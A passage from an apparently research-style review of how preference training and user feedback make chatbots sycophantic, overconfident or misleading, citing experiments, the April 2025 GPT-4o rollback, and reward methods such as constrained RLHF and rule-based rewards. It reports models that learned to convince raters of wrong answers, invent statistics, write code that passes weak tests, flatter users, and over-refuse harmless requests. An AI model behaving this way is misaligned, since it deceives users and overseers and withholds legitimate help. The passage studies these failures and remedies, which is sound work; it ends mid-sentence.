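where β is again the cost of moving away from the starting model. In the earlier worked example, 2% of answers contained an invented fact, which was worth 0.28 points when most raters who missed it liked the extra detail. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an invented fact by exp(2.8), or about 16, and 25% of answers then contain one. If β is 0.05, the figure is 85%. These values of β are only illustrations, but the raters' bias is the same in both cases.

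The formula can also favour honesty. If raters who don't notice the invented fact choose at random, the sound answer keeps an advantage of 0.36 points. With β at 0.1, the share of answers with an invented fact then falls from 2% to less than 0.1%. In an ideal training run, whether a property's weight is positive or negative therefore matters more than its size. Mild undervaluing causes harm when honesty competes with something else that raters like, such as warmth, or when the weight is too small for the reward model to learn.

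Strong optimisation also depends more on the highest scores than on the average. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a trick that the reward model always ranks first. The highest-scoring of 100 random answers will then contain the trick 63% of the time. Shapira and colleagues show that a few sycophantic answers with very high scores can make a model more sycophantic even if answers that correct the user score higher on average. But training has very little sycophancy to amplify if the model almost never agrees with users' false claims.

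They tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers. On the remaining prompts, it made agreement less common. The test shows that the difference in average scores predicts whether optimisation makes agreement more or less common, but it doesn't show that human raters caused the difference.

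### From ratings to sycophancy in Claude 2

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to trace sycophancy from ratings to a trained assistant. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness. A regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices in comparisons held out from training, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

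Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a win, although an authoritative tone sometimes did better. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but a change from 50% to 56% corresponds to 0.24 points of score, close to the 0.28 that caused so much damage in the example above.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer won 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one won 24.9%. Agreeing with a user is often right, so this gap doesn't prove that the raters rewarded flattery. An AI model also judged whether each user's claim deserved agreement. The gap was 14.5 points for accurate factual claims, but only 3.4 for mistaken moral or interpersonal claims. Chatbot Arena was more worrying,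 with a gap of 23.4 points for such mistaken claims. In Community Alignment, the less agreeable answer to these claims won slightly more often.

Sharma and colleagues also tested sycophancy directly with 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. They compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against a bare correction and a correction that explained the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

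Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and the mistaken belief was someone else's, so they had no personal reason to like an answer that agreed with it. Their mistakes therefore probably came from failing to recognise the false answer. The researchers concede that a few of the "misconceptions" may be true.

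Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. The researchers drew up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. This made the model less likely to change its answer to suit the user, and less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to praise a text because the user liked it. It was already sycophantic when this stage began, so earlier training had contributed.

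A reward model can reduce sycophancy but still leave a lot of it. For the hardest misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic and used Claude 2's reward model to select the best. The selected answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available.

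### More convincing, but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training on ratings affects the raters. They trained small models on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice; in the other, it wrote a program. People then had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program to judge whether the work was correct, and they earned more for judging correctly.

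The team trained one question-answering model on votes from Chatbot Arena and another on people's judgements of similar arguments. The team had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so it rewarded the programming model for passing two very simple tests. This imitated the raters, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

| Source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong work accepted as correct, before and after |
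|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. The last column matters most because it covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. On these questions, the model's work became more convincing without becoming more correct. After training, people judging the second model's arguments did worse than random guessing.

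The trained models invented statistics, quoted selectively from the passage and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote, even when they failed the full set. The raters spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from what the reward didn't check, not from reinforcement learning itself. The raters had a clear incentive to reject wrong work, so this is strong evidence for the explanation that they don't see the failure. It is weaker evidence about today's assistants, because the models were small and weak at both tasks. For a stronger model, being right might have been easier than being persuasive.

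*Machine Bullshit* (2025) looks beyond wrong answers to indifference to the truth, which it measures with a "Bullshit Index". Its tests include 2,400 scenarios covering 100 AI assistants. RLHF made this indifference significantly worse. The paper also counts misleading uses of true statements and "weasel words", vague qualifiers that avoid commitment. Weasel words were the most common strategy in political contexts. Vague wording can look like a hedge without telling the user how likely the answer is to be right, so a model that qualifies its claims more often isn't necessarily better calibrated.

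### Calibration before and after training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that post-training improved GPT-4's factuality, but it is also a standard source for the claim that such training harms calibration. For example, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen calibration even when accuracy improves.

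Part of this loss would occur even with perfect raters. Suppose a model is 60% sure that the bridge in the earlier example opened in 1931 and 40% sure it opened in 1932. Before preference training, it might give the first date six times in ten, so how often it gives each date matches its confidence in that date. Once training rewards correct answers, 1931 is the better choice every time. The model then gives that date almost always, even if it is still only 60% sure.

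*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives the related explanation that learning to predict text rewards a model for getting probabilities right, but preference training does not. The paper compared three versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model: the original, one trained to imitate example answers, and one trained further on preferences with direct preference optimisation. The preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

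Stated confidence is a fairer test of what users see. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in three ways and found instruction-tuned models significantly worse calibrated than the original models they were tuned from. That comparison covers all the later training, so it can't isolate the effect of preference ratings. The tuned models may still have an internal measure of their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified an internal signal of confidence in original models and used it to raise or lower the confidence their tuned versions stated.

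Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, come closest to linking overconfidence to the reward. They added a random confidence score, either 0 to 3 or 7 to 10, to identical answers. Reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad. Preference datasets seldom contain explicit confidence scores, so the reward models must have generalised from something else, possibly raters' taste for assertive writing.

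The effect on trained models is less clear than Leng and colleagues suggest. They report that ordinary RLHF harmed calibration, but Llama 3 8B's calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. The changes for Mistral 7B were mostly tiny. Llama's error rose in 9 of 12 comparisons only when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, which gave the reward model a chance to reward high scores.

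Llama's improved calibration reflects higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. On one set of maths problems, ordinary RLHF raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered its calibration error from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence is the sum of its accuracy and calibration error, which was about 99% before training and nearly 100% after. On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, training with confidence prompts raised accuracy only from 41% to 44%, while the implied average confidence rose from 87% to 99%. That is the bias one would expect from the reward models' preferences.

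### When preference training has little effect, or helps

The strongest recent evidence against blaming ratings comes from Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The table shows sycophancy scores in per cent after the imitation stage, after preference training and in the final model:

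| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer under pressure | 53.4 → 48.0 → 42.6 | 60.5 → 63.8 → 67.9 | 50.9 → 45.1 → 45.7 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 → 91.7 | 79.6 → 81.8 → 93.5 | 84.8 → 92.0 → 93.5 |
| Flattering or indulging the user in advice | 76.6 → 74.2 → 74.5 | 83.9 → 87.9 → 86.8 | 74.5 → 73.7 → 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. They also point out that the imitation stage used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training, and that the most sycophantic datasets all came from the imitation stage.

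Some of the later changes were larger than the percentages suggest. Tülu 3 resisted the user's opinion in 15.2% of cases before preference training and 8.0% afterwards, so resistance fell by almost half. Yang and colleagues also found that, for all three models, the chosen answers in the preference data leaned more towards sycophancy than the rejected ones. Some of the examples in the imitation stage came from frontier models that had been through preference training, so ratings may also have contributed indirectly. A first check did not support this, since a public dataset of human preferences scored lower for sycophancy than either kind of training data.

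These results are compatible with the theory of amplification. Shapira and colleagues found that the reward favoured agreement on some prompts and correction on a larger number. A model trained on both kinds could become more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others, with little change on average. In the results above, preference training made two of the three models better at standing by correct answers to maths and medical questions, but made none of them less likely to echo opinions.

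Outcomes seem to depend on whether the person or program giving the reward can recognise the better answer. Training on true correctness helped in Wen and colleagues' experiments, as did hindsight ratings in the shopping experiment. The reward model that Sharma and colleagues studied was much more reliable on easy misconceptions than on hard ones. Preference training can therefore make a model more truthful overall while making its remaining errors harder to spot.

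The conclusion also depends on the baseline. Yang and colleagues found that all three original models abandoned correct answers more often than the final models did, so by that comparison the later training helped overall. For OLMo 3, all of the improvement came from the imitation stage, and the stages after it undid part of that improvement.

### AI judges and checkable rewards

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem if the judge is instructed to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because they were likely to favour sycophancy, and had an AI model write grading instructions for them. For social harmony, the judge had to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user is factually wrong. For each value, the researchers then trained one copy of a small model with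 instructions that stressed the value and another with instructions that played it down.

After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%. The gap was 0.3 percentage points after ten steps and was still growing at the end, as expected under the theory of amplification. Stressing the value made the model more sycophantic in all 20 pairs, but the rate with a neutral judge was 37.9%, so any one set of instructions did modest harm. Stressing randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

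Checkable rewards are safer only when the check covers what matters. Wen and colleagues used a checkable programming reward with no human ratings, but the model still learned to write programs that fooled people because the reward's two simple tests were not enough. Training on one checkable skill can also affect other behavior. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, during its final stage of training on checkable tasks, after preference training had ended.

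Rewarding only correct answers can also teach a model to guess. If a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, so the model scores higher by guessing than by admitting ignorance. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* argues that this kind of scoring encourages hallucinations. Developers can avoid this by scoring the model's confidence too. *CALIBER* (2026), for example, trains models with rewards for both correctness and calibration. Such scoring needs a known answer, so it is hard to apply to advice about a quarrel with a sister or a judgement about a business plan.

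Optimisation will exploit whatever a judge overlooks or wrongly rewards, whether the judge is a person, an AI model or a test. To that extent, the experiments on human ratings still apply to current training, but the size of the bias may differ from what they measured. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18% to 47.88% across 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, which newer models have since replaced. This range suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal, but the companies don't publish enough about their training to show which choices matter.

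## Feedback from users of deployed chatbots

OpenAI and Meta have disclosed that they trained models partly on reactions from their users, such as thumbs-up clicks and heart emojis. Users also react in words, by complaining or saying thanks in their next message. They have real questions and a stake in the answers, which participants in rating experiments often lack. But users choose when to react, and they usually give no feedback.

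### Complaints outnumber thanks

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They took 10,000 cases in which a user sent another message after an answer, and had an AI model judge from that message how satisfied the user was. The model rated about 82% of the messages neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The researchers read a sample themselves and found that about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

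This looks like the must-be pattern, in which users say nothing when the chatbot works and complain when it fails. But it may only reflect how people talk to tools. Even a delighted user may go straight on to the next task, because thanking the chatbot has no practical benefit, whereas a complaint such as "I asked for Python, not C++" can get the user a better answer. The figures also combine all properties. To show that accuracy is a must-be property, researchers would have to find that it draws fewer thanks, relative to complaints, than a property that delights people, such as humour.

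The ratio of 17 to 1 also depends heavily on what counts as positive. Peng and colleagues told the AI model to accept only strong, explicit evidence. They also removed user messages of fewer than five words, and if that rule covered follow-up messages, it would have removed "Thanks, that's perfect". *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also used WildChat but counted nine signs of satisfaction, including jokes, personal details and a friendly goodbye. It found 27,711 dissatisfied messages and 8,186 satisfied ones, a ratio of 3.4 to 1. About 87% of the 148,715 conversations contained neither.

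Most of these complaints may have nothing to do with honesty. Only one of the nine signs of dissatisfaction that Shi and colleagues used was the user pointing out a factual error. Others included asking for a revision, wanting more detail and disliking the style.

### When users complain about a correct refusal

Peng and colleagues went on to label about 186,000 answers by how users had reacted, and trained reward models to predict the labels. They had noticed that some users complained when the chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request. An AI model therefore checked the complaints for such cases, and the researchers corrected 572 labels, or 0.3% of the total. The table shows how a small reward model performed with and without this correction:

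| Training labels | Ranked the refusal first when the request should be refused | Ranked the helpful answer first when the request was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about correct refusals left in | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| 572 labels corrected | 90.4% | 72.0% |

With the users' complaints left in, the reward model usually scored answers above refusals for requests that should have been refused, so training an assistant with it would encourage harmful compliance. The correction largely fixed this, but the share of harmless requests for which the reward model scored a refusal higher rose from 3% to 28%. An assistant trained with the corrected model could therefore learn to over-refuse.

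Most of the change was a general shift towards refusing. The odds that the model ranked a refusal first rose about 24-fold for requests that should be refused, but also about 13-fold for harmless ones. If refusing a harmless request were as bad as helping with a dangerous one, the correction would be worth making only if at least 29% of requests should be refused. The true share is probably far lower in everyday use, but helping with one dangerous request can do more harm than many needless refusals. Developers have to decide how to weigh the two mistakes, since this can't be determined from the complaints.

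The exact figures also depend on other choices. Peng and colleagues had added about 12,000 positive labels by assuming that users who approved of one answer also approved of similar answers nearby. Without those labels, the same correction still raised the first figure (from 39.7% to 68.3%) and lowered the second (from 95.5% to 77.5%), but the trade-off was less pronounced.

A few hundred labels may have mattered so much because users rarely thank a chatbot for refusing. If nearly all the refusals in the data came with complaints, the reward model had few examples of good refusals to learn from.

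Peng and colleagues call these complaints unjustified because their AI model counted a refusal as correct if the request involved things like illegal acts, violence or sexual content. But as with the LMArena votes against refusals, some of these users may have just wanted the content. When Shi and colleagues had AI models use users' complaints to write better answers, they also instructed the models to make the answers safe, because some users wanted harmful content.

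### Corrections and applause

Complaints can teach a reward model to value accuracy. The larger of the two models that Peng and colleagues trained scored 69.7% on a test of choosing the correct answer when the wrong one had the more appealing style, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. Peng and colleagues suggest that users often complain about long but wrong answers. However, the AI model that assigned the labels may account for some of the gain, because its instructions allowed it to judge the answer's quality when the user's reaction was unclear.

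Positive feedback seems to be a worse training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict which of its chatbot's messages would get a heart. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation on a warm note. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, even though users tended to give hearts to factual answers they thought were correct. It also sometimes penalised valid refusals. Filtering the training data with a simple safety classifier barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to counteract this.

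Meta then trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in how much weight the heart score had, and tested each on at least a million prompts from live users. The version with the most weight got 28% more hearts than the version with none (about 128 per 100,000 messages, up from 100). Its helpfulness score, from a reward model trained on expert ratings, fell by 16%, and its safety score fell too. This version was also more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions, and said goodbye when users weren't leaving, because messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. A smaller weight raised hearts by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by only 4%.

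The design of the feedback interface may affect what people report. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. About 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, but only 29% had written a comment. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve the system's performance. Concern about social or ethical problems was their least common listed motive, although OpenAI had asked for reports of harmful answers and had run a competition for them. Cooper and Zafiroglu blame the interface, which collects quick individual verdicts and gives users no way to discuss them. But the survey didn't compare interfaces, so the users may have cared more about performance.

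Users couldn't change their feedback after submitting it, which matters for calibration whatever their motives. A person who gave a confident answer a thumbs-up and learned a week later that it was wrong couldn't retract the rating. In the shopping experiment, the second rating, given after people learned the truth, was the one that exposed the misleading chatbot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

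On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that one of several changes in the update was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It gave more weight to the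 users' results than to the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI reported these events and test results without figures, and its explanation of the cause is an inference. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the fuller account, OpenAI said it believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The company didn't publish a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that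 signal contributed.

In the user test, people's immediate reactions favoured a model that OpenAI withdrew within days for being too flattering. Flattery may please people in a single answer but become obvious when every answer contains it. That would fit the experiments on flattery, in which people's reactions seemed to depend on whether they could tell that the agreement was automatic. But this explanation is weaker evidence about ratings than the test itself. OpenAI rolled the update back because the model fell short of the company's own expectations, and did not report that the users who had liked it in testing changed their minds.

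OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, listen more to its expert testers, let volunteers try some models early and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because he didn't think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

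Feedback from the same interface had been useful before. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI used answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false, along with other comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 hallucinate less than its predecessor. Flagging an answer as false identifies a specific failure, while a thumbs-up may mean only that the answer was pleasant to read.

### Protests over the loss of GPT-4o

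In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then restored it as an option within days, after users protested. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Many users also objected to having the choice taken away.

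*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the campaign until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and an AI model sorted them by reason, assigning up to two per post. Trust or a continuing relationship appeared in 37% of those posts, GPT-4o's style or the quality of its answers in 31%, users' rights in 29%, and the lack of an equal replacement in 28%.

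OpenAI had removed the most sycophantic version more than three months before these protests began, so they are not clear evidence of demand for flattery. A person can miss a warm tone, or a model that suited their work, without wanting false praise. People also protest when companies retire other models. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported similar complaints in November 2026 from users who considered the replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

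The protesters were also a small and unusually committed group. The posts in Wu's study came from 6,270 accounts, about ten posts each, and 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese technology report, found the campaign still active eight months after the withdrawal. OpenAI (2026) justified the withdrawal by noting that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure measures how many people actively selected an older model, not how many preferred its answers.

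The protests nevertheless influenced later models. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and adjustable warmth. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* likewise say that GPT-5.3 Instant reflects user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow. Neither document explains whether the feedback was used as a reward signal or only informed the designers' decisions.

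OpenAI also planned to reduce "unnecessary refusals" and preachy answers in response to complaints. It didn't explain in the announcement how it separates these complaints from complaints about correct refusals.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for conversations with Claude that could distort users' beliefs, take over their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers suggest this may reveal a weakness in training on short-term preferences, but they also allow that people may sincerely want to defer to an AI.

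### People who say nothing

Feedback from a tiny share of users can mislead a developer even if every click is sincere. Suppose 1,000 people receive the same false answer. Of the 900 who believe it, 18 (2%) click thumbs-up. Of the 100 who spot the error, 10 click thumbs-down, and the other 90 rephrase the question, look elsewhere or leave. As a result, 64% of the ratings are positive, although everyone who noticed the error was dissatisfied.

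Lai and Wu both draw on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "voice" (complaining) and "exit" (leaving) as responses to a product or organisation getting worse. Feedback buttons and complaints record voice but not exit. The WildChat labels have the same gap because they depend on the user's next message, and the last answer in a conversation has none, whether the user left satisfied or gave up. The earlier Korean survey, in which dissatisfied chatbot users tended to leave rather than complain, suggests that this gap could hide many failures. Among 78 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had not used any of ChatGPT's feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing about them.

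A company can measure exit by counting who comes back. At Meta, new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later, and those who gave more thumbs-down were less likely. But Han and colleagues warn that return visits are much harder than hearts to predict from individual answers. People may also return to a chatbot that misleads them, as long as they don't find out. In the Claude conversations, most users who adopted a false belief with the AI's encouragement and acted on it still believed it, so they had no reason to complain.

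Only users can give feedback, so the data leave out anyone else harmed by an answer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called people it had never heard from "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about the relationship. A user who wanted that judgment may click thumbs-up, but the person it describes cannot rate it.

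## Tests of remedies: separate ratings, rules and rubrics

Developers can go beyond a single overall rating or click by asking raters narrower questions, giving them more information, or rewarding a property directly whether raters like it or not. Which of these helps depends on whether raters discount the property, miss it or dislike it.

### Separate ratings and a limit on harm

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a research chatbot from DeepMind. Raters judged it one rule at a time against 23 rules, such as not pretending to be human. They agreed more about specific rules than about whether an answer was harmful in general (0.53 against 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement). Classifiers trained on the rule-by-rule judgements were also better at telling bad answers from acceptable ones. When people tried to trick the finished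 chatbot into breaking a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time.

Raters can also judge parts of an answer separately. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) cites 2023 work by Wu and others in which labels marked the type of error in stretches of text shorter than a sentence. With such labels, a false date lowers the answer's score even if the rest of it is charming.

For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers check each answer against 14 categories of harm, label it safe or unsafe, and then rank the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement between raters was 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall verdict. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset with similar labels, an answer's helpfulness score had no significant correlation with whether it was safe, which is why one score is not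 enough. The developer still has to combine the separate ratings.

Comparisons can show that one answer is safer than another but not whether either is safe enough, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores. Dai and colleagues used the safe-or-unsafe labels to set the zero point of a separate "cost" score, so that unsafe answers tend to score above zero and safe ones below it.

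A developer can then set a limit on harm. If r is the helpfulness score, c the cost and d the limit, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the aim of this training as

maximise average r, subject to average c ≤ d

and the quantity that the training program works with, known as the Lagrangian, as

average of [r − λ × (c − d)]

The developer chooses a limit on the average harm score, and the program adjusts λ, the weight on harm, to meet it. The program raises λ while the score is above the limit and lowers it, to zero if necessary, once the score is below. At any moment, the objective is a weighted sum of helpfulness and harm.

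A limit suits a must-be property better than a fixed weight does, because it penalises a shortfall but gives no credit for excess. With a fixed weight, enough helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm. Extra caution also keeps earning credit even when answers are already safe, which encourages over-refusal.

Suppose a developer can choose between three versions of an assistant. The cautious one scores 5 for helpfulness and answers 0.5% of requests harmfully, the balanced one scores 7 with 2%, and the bold one scores 9 with 6%. If the developer picks the most helpful version with no more than 2% harmful answers, the balanced one is chosen. A fixed weight selects it only if each percentage point of harmful answers subtracts between 0.5 and 1.33 points from the helpfulness score. A smaller penalty selects the bold version, and a larger one selects the cautious version. The developer would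 have to guess this range in advance, and the range would change whenever the model improved.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. In GPT-4's comparisons of the answers, the extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones improved both, but by less than the adjustable weight did. Over three rounds of training with the limit, the share of answers that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%. The drop can't all be attributed to the limit, because the starting model was weak even for 2023 and the researchers added prompts aimed at its known failures after the first round.

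The limit also applies only to the average across answers, because Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to stay within it but found this hard to train for. Many harmless answers can therefore offset a few very harmful ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets even this average limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that either guarantee this with high probability or constrain the whole distribution of harm scores. None of these methods helps if the people who label harm don't recognise it.

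### Rules for behaviour that raters dislike

Raters who dislike refusals will mark them down on any form that asks what they prefer. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, therefore left the decision about when to refuse to a written policy. This OpenAI team sorted requests into those the model should refuse briefly, those it should refuse with empathy (such as requests for methods of self-harm) and those it should fulfil. They broke the policy down into simple statements for an AI grader to judge true or false, such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer criticises the user's values". The reward was

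total reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + …

where each φ is the grader's probability that a statement, or a combination of statements, is true. A program then chose the weights w so that the total reward ranked example answers in the order the policy required. For a request that the model should refuse, a polite refusal comes first, a judgemental one lower and compliance last. If the helpfulness score favours the compliant answer by 3 points, the rules have to favour the refusal by more than 3.

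The model trained this way scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety ratings and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful. The rules and the human ratings produced similar levels of safety, but the human ratings led to many more refusals of safe requests. This is evidence that ratings don't always undervalue refusal, since raters whose instructions stress safety without much detail can reward too much of it. Mu and colleagues also found that when users were at risk of self-harm, some raters favoured answers that gave a US hotline number, which would not help people in other countries.

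The method needs a capable grader. The largest model tested judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%. Constitutional AI, an earlier method from Anthropic, uses broader written principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. Mu and colleagues object that this leaves the AI judge to decide what counts as harmful. But a broad principle can cover a case that nobody foresaw, which a list of specific statements can't.

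Swapping the labels on unsafe LMArena votes and correcting complaints about refusals, both described earlier, are simpler ways to put a policy above users' verdicts. The second risked over-refusal, and a correction for sycophancy could overshoot too. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, tested this with 1,000 questions, each in four versions: with no hint, a wrong hint, a correct hint or irrelevant information. Given a wrong hint, one small model failed 35.0% of the questions it otherwise answered correctly, and another failed 31.5%.

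When Sun and colleagues trained the second model only on cases with wrong hints, it resisted them slightly better but became much worse at using correct ones. Training equally on all four versions cut the spoiled answers to 16.3% and 20.6%, with no loss of accuracy on the other versions. A sycophancy test with only wrong hints would not reveal the difference, because a model that ignored everything users told it would pass.

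### Helping raters see errors

Sparrow's raters saw evidence from a web search beside answers to factual questions, so they could compare a claim with its source. The same researchers had mixed results when they gave raters written critiques of answers. Experts can catch errors that crowdworkers miss, but they are expensive. They may be more useful for writing criteria in advance than for rating answers, since an AI judge can apply one doctor's criteria to thousands of answers.

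Instructions to put correctness first, like those Ouyang and colleagues gave for their final evaluations, should help with raters who notice errors but discount them. They could backfire with raters who miss errors and take confident detail as a sign of accuracy. Letting raters declare a tie when they can't tell which answer is more accurate might work better. In the last row of the earlier worked example, raters notice only 20% of invented facts, and the sound answer wins 43% of comparisons. If everyone who misses the invention declares a tie, and the developer discards ties, the sound answer wins 95% of the remaining comparisons. If only half of them do, it wins 52%. Ties therefore help only if raters know when they can't judge, and even if they always do, the developer discards 80% of the comparisons. Hindsight ratings avoid this problem because raters judge after learning the truth.

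When a question has a known answer, developers can score the model without raters. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame hallucinations partly on the right-or-wrong scoring described earlier, which most tests use and which rewards guessing. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Kalai's birthday, even though it was told to answer only if it knew the date. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding special tests for hallucination won't be enough and that the scoring of the main tests has to change.

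*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common alternative: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error (this λ is a fixed penalty, unlike the adjustable weight above). A model that has a probability p of being right gains by answering if

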